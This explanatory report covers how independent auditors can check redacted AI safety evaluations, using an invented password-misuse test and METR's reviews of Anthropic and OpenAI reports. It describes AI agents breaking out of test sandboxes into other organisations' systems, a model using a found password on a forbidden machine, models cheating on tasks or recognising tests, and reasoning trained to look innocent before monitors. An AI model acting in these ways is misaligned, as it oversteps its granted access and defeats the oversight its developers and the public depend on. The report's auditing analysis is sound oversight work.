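# Independent verification of redacted AI evaluation results: how outside auditors can check results, fixes and release decisions

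## What a redacted evaluation report asks outsiders to trust

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, then publish an account of the tests. The public version often leaves out material, and only some of the gaps are marked with a black bar or a note. In independent verification, someone outside the company checks whether the account is true, usually with access to at least some of the unpublished material.

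On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Both companies then promised more outside scrutiny. In September, executives of six companies signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

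### Evaluations, system cards and risk reports

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes four ways of running one. The quickest is to ask the model a set of questions and have software grade the answers against a rubric written by experts. Testers can also run the model as an agent, giving it tools to work through a task of many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model or get round its safeguards. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Every run produces a transcript, a full record of what the model did, including its written reasoning if the developer keeps that.

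Even an honest, unredacted test result is limited evidence. AISI, writing before February 2025, thought the science of testing was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. The developers and evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 still considered it far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

The system card is one of the two main kinds of document in which developers publish their results. It comes out with a new model and describes the model's tests and safeguards. In the card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, for instance, Anthropic reported on a variety of cyber evaluations and on attempts by its own staff and outsiders to break the models' cyber safeguards. It concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". NPR noted that companies sometimes give few details of how they arrived at such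 results.

A risk report is a written argument about how much danger a company's models pose, with supporting evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires one every three to six months. In each report, the company must name the threat models (the specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe), give the test results and safeguards for each model covered, estimate the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer approve the report and make the final decision on deployment.

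### One finding, from test to release

In an invented example, a developer is about to release a model and wants to know whether it stays within limits on its access. Staff build a simulated office network, give the model a programming job inside it, and run the job 400 times with small variations. In 12 runs, or 3%, the model comes across an administrator's password in a log file and uses it to open a machine it had been instructed not to access.

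At this point the company has 400 transcripts, the exact instructions, the code that scored the runs, and a record of which checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in its training) it tested. It also has whatever it left out of the count, such as pilot runs, crashed runs, and perhaps a harsher version of the test that somebody dropped. An outsider sees none of this and probably doesn't know the test exists.

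The system card then covers the test in one paragraph, which gives the 3% figure and mentions unauthorised use of credentials, but the description of the network and the wording of the instructions are redacted. Without those details, an outsider can't interpret the figure. If the instructions opened with a flat ban on touching that machine, 3% is rather alarming, but if the ban was in a file that the model had no reason to open, the 12 runs may show little more than that the test was badly built.

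The company fixes the problem in two ways. It trains the model further on examples of leaving found passwords alone, and it adds a monitor, a second program that watches the model's actions and halts a run when the model uses an unfamiliar password. Staff repeat the test and the model misbehaves in 1 run out of 400, so the card reports a fall from 3% to 0.25%. Even if that count is accurate, it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The outsider also cannot see the training examples to check whether they resembled the test. This matters because tuning a model's performance on the same tasks used to measure it inflates the score, which is why AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. The outsider also cannot see whether the monitor runs everywhere the model does or ran only in the retest.

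The last thing outsiders have to trust is the release decision. Senior staff receive a memo, one of them argues for waiting a month, another answers that the monitor is cheap and works, and the chief executive signs off. The company then publishes a line in a risk report stating that it judges the risk low and has released the model with monitoring. It doesn't publish the memo or the argument, or disclose whether it had decided in advance how many bad runs would be too many.

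### What would settle each claim

A company that writes "we found a problem, fixed it and released the model" is making separate claims about the test result, the fix and the release decision, and one can be true without the others. The reported result may be accurate even if the fix is useless. Or the fix may work, but executives may have approved the release before anyone repeated the test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should check AI companies, defines four kinds of checking. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them, so it covers more than tests on a model. An assessment involves either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based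 examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The frontier AI audits proposed in the paper also require the auditor to be a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". In the invented case, running the password test is evaluation, and confirming that 12 of the 400 transcripts show what the card reports is verification. An audit could include both and also examine the memo. In this report, "auditor" means anyone who does this work, including people who call themselves evaluators, assessors or reviewers.

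To verify the result, an auditor needs the transcripts, or a sample picked by the auditor rather than the company, along with the instructions, the scoring code and a count of all runs, including those that crashed. An auditor with access to the same checkpoint can also repeat the test. Little of this is normally public. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

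Checking the fix requires a new test, on tasks that nobody used to build it, and evidence that it is switched on wherever the model runs. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the filters did not run until April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the ordinary records did not show the gap. Tests of the filters themselves could still have produced good results throughout that time.

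Anthropic then had one of its models search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from red teaming, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The company raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low, and conceded that other gaps of the same kind, unknown to it, were now more likely. The disclosure is unusually frank, but it still rests on Anthropic's search of its own records.

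To check a release decision, an auditor needs documents showing the limits the company set beforehand, the evidence executives had when they decided, and the objections staff raised, because no test of the model can settle whether the decision was sound. Outsiders rarely see any of these. One exception is the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a review of the draft by one of the company's own Claude models, with access to internal messages and documents. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that this decision "was genuinely contested inside the company".

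An auditor with the full record could establish what the executives knew and whether they followed their own rules. But two people who agree about every document may still disagree about whether the risk was worth taking.

### Why companies remove text

Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redaction, and allows for others. Each of the four can be legitimate.

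Intellectual property is the most familiar reason for redaction. The training examples that fixed the password habit cost money to develop, and a rival who read them could copy them for free. Commercial sensitivity also covers facts that are not inventions, such as a model's cost or size. Legal obligations include export controls, national security restrictions, and contracts that require the company to keep a partner's information private.

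Security redactions hide how the defences work, because someone who knows exactly which actions set off the monitor in the invented case also knows which ones don't. With dangerous knowledge, the test material is itself hazardous, because a company might have to publish a model's help with a pathogen to prove that the help is real. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models for fear of misuse.

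Sometimes a developer withholds details because the affected parties ask it to. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had used the websites of federal, regional and local authorities in unintended ways, but it did not say which ones because those affected had asked it not to. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reported this in *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg.

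Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing to the company. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave one general explanation for its redactions, which was that the text would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic (2025) had used nearly the same wording in a pilot report the previous October. In both cases the company weighed these considerations itself, although it asked reviewers to comment on the outcome. Its current policy goes somewhat further. Anthropic now undertakes to disclose the existence of every redaction and to aim for a brief justification, but it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

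A single redaction can also remove a whole incident. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic blacked out one that the Claude review ranked among the most informative about the models' alignment. According to the review, Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair.

### Removed text and evidence that was never there

When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it counted five redactions, each marked with a footnote, so readers of the public version can see where text is missing. But METR also had evidence that was never part of the report, and no footnote marks it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) carries over evidence from an earlier review, including a draft of an internal Anthropic review and the company's answers to more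 than two dozen questions.

Most of the evidence in the invented case was never in the report. The redaction hides the network and the instructions, but an unredacted copy would still lack the 400 transcripts, the crashed runs and the executives' memo.

An auditor who sees only the unredacted report can judge the company's reasoning and see what was withheld from the public, but has to take the company's word for the underlying evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

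People with less access have to guess what a report leaves out. After the July incidents, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered which models, dates and kinds of evaluation those runs covered, what instructions the models had received, or what their reasoning traces showed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) took the August report as moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

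Sometimes the company has not found the evidence either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across these in August because they were assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. The missed transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Staff then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. Comparing a redacted text with the full one in July could not have revealed the fourth incident, because nobody at the company had written it down.

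## Reading a redacted report and judging what was removed

Most people only get the public version of a risk report, but they can check parts of it against the company's other public documents. In the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that 0 of 16 staff in an internal survey believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The public system card for the same model includes their earlier answers. Three people had said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's wording somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have put pressure on those five (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). The reviewers had the unredacted report, but they could have spotted this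 from the two public documents.

Comparing documents doesn't help when a passage appears in none of them. The reader then has to decide what to infer from its absence, and a well-known answer from economics is to assume the worst.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) model sellers who know how good their product is. A seller can prove the quality to buyers for free or keep quiet, but can't lie.

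Suppose ten developers run the same safety test and get ten different scores, from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). If they all redact their scores, readers will assume that each scored the average, 5.5. That makes the developers with 6 or more look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers now know that the rest scored between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish too. The developer with 3 then publishes for the same reason, followed by the developer with 2, in a process economists call unravelling. Only the developer with 1 has no reason to publish, but by then readers can infer its score.

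The argument depends on three strong assumptions: readers can trust whatever a company publishes, publishing has no downside for the company, and readers know that the company has a score to publish. The second assumption routinely fails for AI developers' reports, since publishing a filter's design helps people get round the filter. The third often fails too, because outsiders may not know that a test took place.

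Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) analyzes what happens when investors can't be sure whether a manager has any news. Some managers are silent because they have nothing to report, and a manager with bad news can hide among them. Similarly, if many companies redact passages for good reasons, a company can redact a bad result without standing out.

A variant of Dye's argument with invented numbers shows how much cover this gives. The hidden item is a safety score from 0 to 100, higher is better, and every score is equally likely. With probability p, the passage also contains a genuine secret and the company redacts it whatever the score. Otherwise the company is free to choose, and it publishes only if the score is higher than the one readers would assume behind a black bar. Call that assumed score t. Honest redactors make up a share p of all companies, and their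 scores average 50. Concealers make up a share (1 − p) × t/100, and their scores average t/2. If readers reason correctly, t is the average over both groups:

t = [50p + (1 − p) × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (t/100)]

The solution is t = 100 × √p ÷ (1 + √p). When there are no genuine secrets, p and t are both 0, which is the unravelling result again. When a quarter of passages contain a genuine secret, t is about 33, so companies that are free to choose hide the worst third of scores. Half of all reports then contain a redaction, and half of those redactions protect genuine secrets. A redaction should still lower readers' estimate of the score, but from 50 to 33 rather than to 0.

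None of this reasoning works for evidence that never entered the report, because there is no black bar for readers to interpret.

### How far a reviewer's word should move a reader

Readers don't know how companies choose what to redact, but they can make rough guesses and work out what those guesses imply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of risk reports come from companies with a serious finding that the public can't see. Of those reports, 90% contain a redaction, and 60% of the others do too, for ordinary reasons.

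An outside reviewer then reads the full version and says whether the redactions are material, meaning that the removed content would change a reader's view of a conclusion in the report. An independent reviewer declares the redactions immaterial in 10% of the bad cases and 95% of the good ones. A compliant reviewer does the same in the good cases but declares the redactions immaterial in 60% of the bad ones, perhaps to keep the company's goodwill. Out of 1,000 reports, the counts are as follows.

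| What the reader has learned | Reports with a serious finding | Reports without one | Chance of a serious finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The report contains a redaction | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| An independent reviewer calls the redactions immaterial | 18 | 456 | about 4% |
| A compliant reviewer calls them immaterial | 108 | 456 | about 19% |

The redaction alone raises the chance that the company is hiding something serious only from 20% to 27%, because companies with nothing serious to hide also redact often. If only 10% of those companies redacted anything, the same redaction would raise the chance to 69%. A company that redacts freely therefore makes future redactions less informative.

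A reader can learn a great deal or almost nothing from a reviewer's approval. After the compliant reviewer approves the redactions, the reader's estimate of the chance of a serious finding is 19%, about what it was before they opened the report. If the independent reviewer declines to call the redactions immaterial, that chance rises to 87%.

Nobody publishes these error rates. AI reviewers don't have a long record of approvals that later turned out right or wrong, so a reader has to judge from how the reviewer worked and under what conditions.

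### METR's four criteria

METR has reviewed the full and redacted versions of two sabotage risk reports from Anthropic. Anthropic uses "sabotage risk" to mean the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by planting flaws in code that future models could exploit. The pilot report, from October 2025, covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

METR judged the redactions in both reports on the same four criteria. Scope is the general nature and extent of what the company removed. Justification is whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave publicly. In the balancing test, METR weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. Materiality is whether any redaction bears on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

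That wording of materiality is a little narrow. A hidden passage can also be the reason the reviewer agrees with the company, and readers who can't see it have just as much interest in knowing that. In the pilot, METR used the broader sense and considered whether redactions were material to its assessment of the claims.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as relatively small in scope. Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and where its internal research stood. It marked every redaction where the text was missing. METR thought it valuable to confirm this publicly, because otherwise readers couldn't be confident that the rest of the text was intact.

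METR agreed that all the removed text was covered by Anthropic's two stated reasons, misuse risk and commercial sensitivity. It also thought the redactions struck a reasonable balance, because publishing the details would plausibly have helped competitors and, in METR's view, done little or nothing for transparency or safety.

Two of the redactions were material, though. One concerned the increase in effective compute behind Opus 4. Effective compute is an estimate of how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. A modest increase over the previous model would make it less likely that Opus 4 has dangerous abilities that the tests missed. The other redaction concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Most of the report is about Opus 4, so its conclusions apply to Opus 4.1 only if the two models are similar enough.

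METR recommended that Anthropic summarise what it was withholding on these points. In response, Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared an estimate of the increase, along with some details of how the two models differed. METR considered these the only material redactions in the report, and still thought Anthropic was right to make them.

A redaction can therefore be both justified and material. METR reports in the executive summary of its review that the redactions were justified on balance, but it doesn't mention the material ones until several pages later. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that nothing important was missing, even though METR's agreement that the risk was also low for Opus 4.1 rested on redacted information. METR could not check the compute estimates directly either, so on this point the public relies on METR, which relies on Anthropic.

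### The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report twice. Anthropic sent a draft on February 11, 2026, METR commented, and Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends its review of the February draft because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

The two reviews have the same findings about redactions but differ elsewhere. One of Anthropic's main claims was that its current training practices are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. In February, METR found significant issues with the reasoning and only "mostly" agreed. Anthropic's argument had focused on reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success at practice tasks, but METR thought other stages of training could plausibly cause the problem too. After the revision, METR rated the reasoning as sufficient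 and agreed with the claim. In all, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anyone quoting METR's verdict needs to check which version of the report it refers to.

Anthropic attributed four of the five redactions to "intellectual property protection" and the fifth to "public safety reasons". METR found the four appropriately labelled on the whole, but noted that one of the passages contains no intellectual property and is better described as commercially sensitive. For the fifth, METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

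The second correction matters because the public can judge the redaction only by its label. "Public safety" suggests that the hidden passage would help somebody do harm with the model, while "operational security" suggests that it would also expose how the company protects itself. Readers can't check for themselves whether a company is applying these reasons too broadly, so even small corrections from a reviewer are useful.

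On balance, METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

METR's two main objections would still have applied if the full report had been published, because both concerned analysis that the full version also lacked. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence of good behaviour, and that Anthropic hadn't investigated this in enough depth. It also thought that Anthropic had provided very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. The main evidence was the 16-person survey.

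METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Evidence that was in neither version

Anthropic answered METR's questions in private correspondence, and the answers changed METR's ratings more visibly than the redacted passages did.

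One exchange was about reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. If these tasks reward a model for gaining power, training could teach it to seek power elsewhere. Anthropic had used a prompt to scan the environments for such incentives. METR initially rated the lack of information about the scan as a significant issue, but lowered the rating to minor after Anthropic shared more about the results, the human review and some additional scans.

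In the same correspondence, Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, which added some uncertainty because even a few bad environments among those could matter. A basic human check by Anthropic suggested that the unscanned environments were no more worrying than the others, and METR considered most of the doubt resolved. The public learned about the 4% from METR's review.

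Another of Anthropic's answers cast doubt on a result it had already published. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models. It then told METR that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

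Some of Anthropic's answers resolved METR's complaints. METR wanted to know why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and dropped the issue once Anthropic explained the cause. It also had a question about whether the model spells out its reasoning when it cheats on impossible tasks, and dropped it after Anthropic replied that the model generally does.

At least one answer counted against Anthropic's case. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. In February, METR concluded from its own measurements and from what Anthropic told it privately about the changes in scale and training that the changes were too significant for this to be strong reassurance. In March it called them "plausibly" too significant. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and could have vetoed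 it. The only redaction that resulted was that METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about these changes.

METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included each of these private answers in the report. The four criteria therefore cover the five marked passages but not the evidence that most affected the ratings.

In the pilot, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted the company to confirm before METR relied on them. One was that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look more innocent than it was. This matters because people and software monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a model trained to write harmless-looking reasoning could learn to hide its motives.

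Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR also interviewed an employee who hadn't seen the company's answers and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had managed only one such interview by the time of publication. METR published the list of assumptions but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

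An independent reviewer's approval is less informative when serious findings can be left out of the report. In the invented example, 180 reports had both a redaction and a serious finding. Suppose that in half of them the finding is in a log or a message that nobody put in the report. The reviewer compares the two texts and wrongly approves only 9 of the 90 reports where the finding is in the redacted passages. In the other 90 there is nothing to notice, so the reviewer approves about 86, the same rate as for clean reports. The chance of a serious finding after approval is then about 17% instead of 4%, which makes the approval hardly more informative than the compliant reviewer's, even though the reviewer is as independent as before.

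### The redaction summary statement

Companies redact auditors' reports as well as their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to work at OpenAI and study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has a "redaction summary statement" on its first page, which states that, except where the text explicitly notes it, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

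OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers about the gap. The statement covers cases where they couldn't agree. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important and on not mentioning the removal, METR could not have published the statement in this form. The statement's absence would then have been a warning to readers, though METR couldn't have told them what the warning was about.

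A standard sentence that auditors can use only when it's true partly restores the conditions for unravelling. Outside readers don't know when there is an unmarked gap, but they would notice if the sentence were missing. This works best if auditors use the same wording every time.

The exception at the start of the sentence covers redactions that METR noted in the text. Any of those could matter, so readers still have to go through the notes. For example, OpenAI removed some figures on the length of the transcripts. It also limited METR to thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' written reasoning, although METR's private report to OpenAI had contained over a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

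The statement also can't cover what METR never saw, so it is easier to sign when the investigation is narrow. OpenAI set the dates in scope, from June 26 to July 13. METR didn't look into earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's planned remediation. A small fraction of the agents' relevant communication and activity was also missing from METR's datasets. A damaging fact about any of this could be true without being "important to our conclusions", because METR drew no conclusions there.

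The statement also doesn't cover changes that aren't redactions. OpenAI commented on the draft, and METR edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that these considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers can't see how the draft read before the edits.

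METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 offers a more detailed alternative. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material removed from the report: details and specific wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that OpenAI had received on August 1. He added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. A list like this lets readers judge for themselves whether the missing items sound important. Sato's comment also covers tone, which the later statement leaves out. However, readers had to find this information in a comment thread.

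### What to disclose about the audit itself

Readers need information about the audit as well as the model to tell an independent reviewer from a compliant one. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes six standard items for auditors to report, based on a review of 25 papers on AI evaluation and interviews with 10 experts. An auditor can publish these items as a separate card or include them in an existing report.

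They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, by developers and outside evaluators, giving each report 0, 1 or 2 points per item based on how thoroughly it covered that item. The table shows the average scores, with METR's disclosures about the Hugging Face investigation as an example of what an entry can look like.

| Item | What an auditor should disclose | Average score (out of 2) | METR on the Hugging Face investigation |
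|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise and background of the auditors | 0.75 | Names the three investigators and their employers |
| What | Scope and goal of the evaluation, and when its findings expire | 1.25 | Seven questions, within dates that OpenAI set |
| How | Procedures, and how to interpret the results | 1.15 | Delegated much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents" |
| Access and resources | Access to the system, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 | Six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts |
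| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and who paid them | 0.15 | Took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free API credits |
| Review | Independent review of the methods, and a way to submit corrections | 1.10 | Received feedback from OpenAI, which could also redact the text |

The reports score lowest on access and integrity, the items a reader most needs to judge an auditor's approval. Only 7 of the 20 reports specified the auditors' access and resources. Only 3 gave details of how the auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to take the tests for comparison with the AI. Official guidance doesn't help much, since only 8 of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues checked called for disclosures about integrity, and only 2 about access.

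The scores measure disclosure, so they don't show whether an audit was any good. A report earns full marks for review if its authors admit that nobody reviewed it and justify this. A three-point scale is also crude, and Staufer and colleagues concede that an audit card can contain false statements which are hard to check. The card is still very practical for a redacted report because most of the information in it isn't secret. A company may have good reasons to hide how its filters work, but it's much harder to see why it would need to hide how many days the auditor had. The auditor can redact any item that really is confidential and leave the others.

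Staufer and colleagues' review item refers to an independent check of the auditor's methods. OpenAI's comments on METR's draft can't replace that check, because OpenAI was the company under investigation.

None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would expire, for example after further training of the model or a change in how people use it. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report does something close to this. It lists the claims that must hold for its conclusions to apply to other models in the near future. METR wanted the list to include the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one does, readers should stop relying on that part of the assessment, because the developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage.

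The integrity item covers who chooses the reviewer as well as who pays. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and reviews, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to let it in, and a company that dislikes a review can decline to invite the reviewer back. It would help if the request for a review came from someone other than the executives responsible for the report. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. As thezvi pointed out, it had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

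## Agreeing what the auditor may see

An auditor and a company settle most of the terms of access before the work starts, and those terms determine which of the company's claims anyone can check. For instance, an auditor who accepts a week with the finished model can say little about how the company trained it.

### What each kind of access is for

In the invented password case, the company claims that its model misused a password in 12 of 400 runs, and that extra training and a monitor fixed the problem. Suppose an auditor is negotiating the access needed to check these claims.

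The auditor has to ask for the model versions needed to check each claim. To check a claim that extra training changed a result, the auditor needs the checkpoints from before and after that training, not just the released version. The auditor may also want a version without the usual safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that can't do it, so refusals make it hard to check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided both the final checkpoint and what METR (2026) calls a "railfree" version.

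Access to the model's written reasoning helps an auditor check the claim that a poor score reflects a real limit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of access options, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, that it helps evaluators tell refusals and apparent underperformance from a true ceiling on ability. In the password case, the reasoning could also show whether the model had read the ban on touching the machine.

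New tests cannot establish what a model has already done. If the company claims that its models never tried to get round their restrictions while staff were using them, the auditor needs transcripts of that use, including ones that no monitor flagged, because the claim also covers any attempts the monitors missed.

Training data and code matter when the auditor checks the claim that the fix taught the model a general habit, because the training examples may have been near copies of the test.

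Employees may be the only people who know some facts. An auditor can't prove from the 400 transcripts that there were only 400 runs, but an employee who tried a harsher version of the test and dropped it would know there were more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

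Time matters most when the company claims that a thorough search found nothing. Evaluators with more time can design, debug and rerun their own tests, but according to Charnock and colleagues they usually get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mother Jones reported that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack first had two days at OpenAI, and got six in total only because the company invited them back twice.

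The last choice is whose machines to use. An auditor working from its own computers usually reaches the model through an API, an interface that passes queries to the company's servers. The auditor can't use it to check the claim that the monitor runs wherever the model does, because that requires looking inside the company's systems. Working on the company's machines can solve this problem, but it lets the company record every file the auditor opens. Charnock and colleagues recommend such records as a security measure, which is sensible, but the company can also use them to see which suspicions the auditor is following up.

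Companies have reasons to refuse some of these requests. Outsiders with deep access could leak secrets, misuse a model without safeguards, or accidentally carry know-how from one company to another. Supervising them also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have found workable answers, such as accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and a designated liaison. They consider leaks unlikely and conclude that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks.

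### Two scales with similar names

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, information about them and time. Appropriate may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which they believe correspond to the three phrases.

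The levels combine two scales, one for access to the model and one for information about it. Black-box access, at AL1, lets evaluators send the model queries and read its answers and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access, at AL2, adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how probable the model rated each possible next word. White-box access, at AL3, covers everything, including the gradients (the signals developers use to adjust a model in training) and the ability to train the model further. The information provided can include details of the training data, the company's own test results, how it deploys the model and how its safeguards work.

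The password test shows how extra model access helps. If the retrained model misuses the password in one run in a thousand, there is a 67% chance that 400 runs will show no misuse. A black-box evaluator would need thousands of runs to measure a rate that low. An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can stop the model just after it finds the password and see how likely it is to start typing the forbidden command. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the choice of moment and command, but the evaluator doesn't have to wait for a rare event. An evaluator with white-box access could also train the model a little on unrelated work and see whether the misuse returns, which would suggest that the fix was shallow.

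Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the company as a whole.

| Level | What the auditor has to work with | What the auditor can conclude | When to use it, according to the proposal |
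|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Whether basic testing finds dangerous abilities or weaknesses | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | More precisely what the model can do and where it is vulnerable | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate estimate of the model's risk | Step changes in capability, decisions that depend on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools make it possible |
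| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system, if that information is right | Now, as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models |
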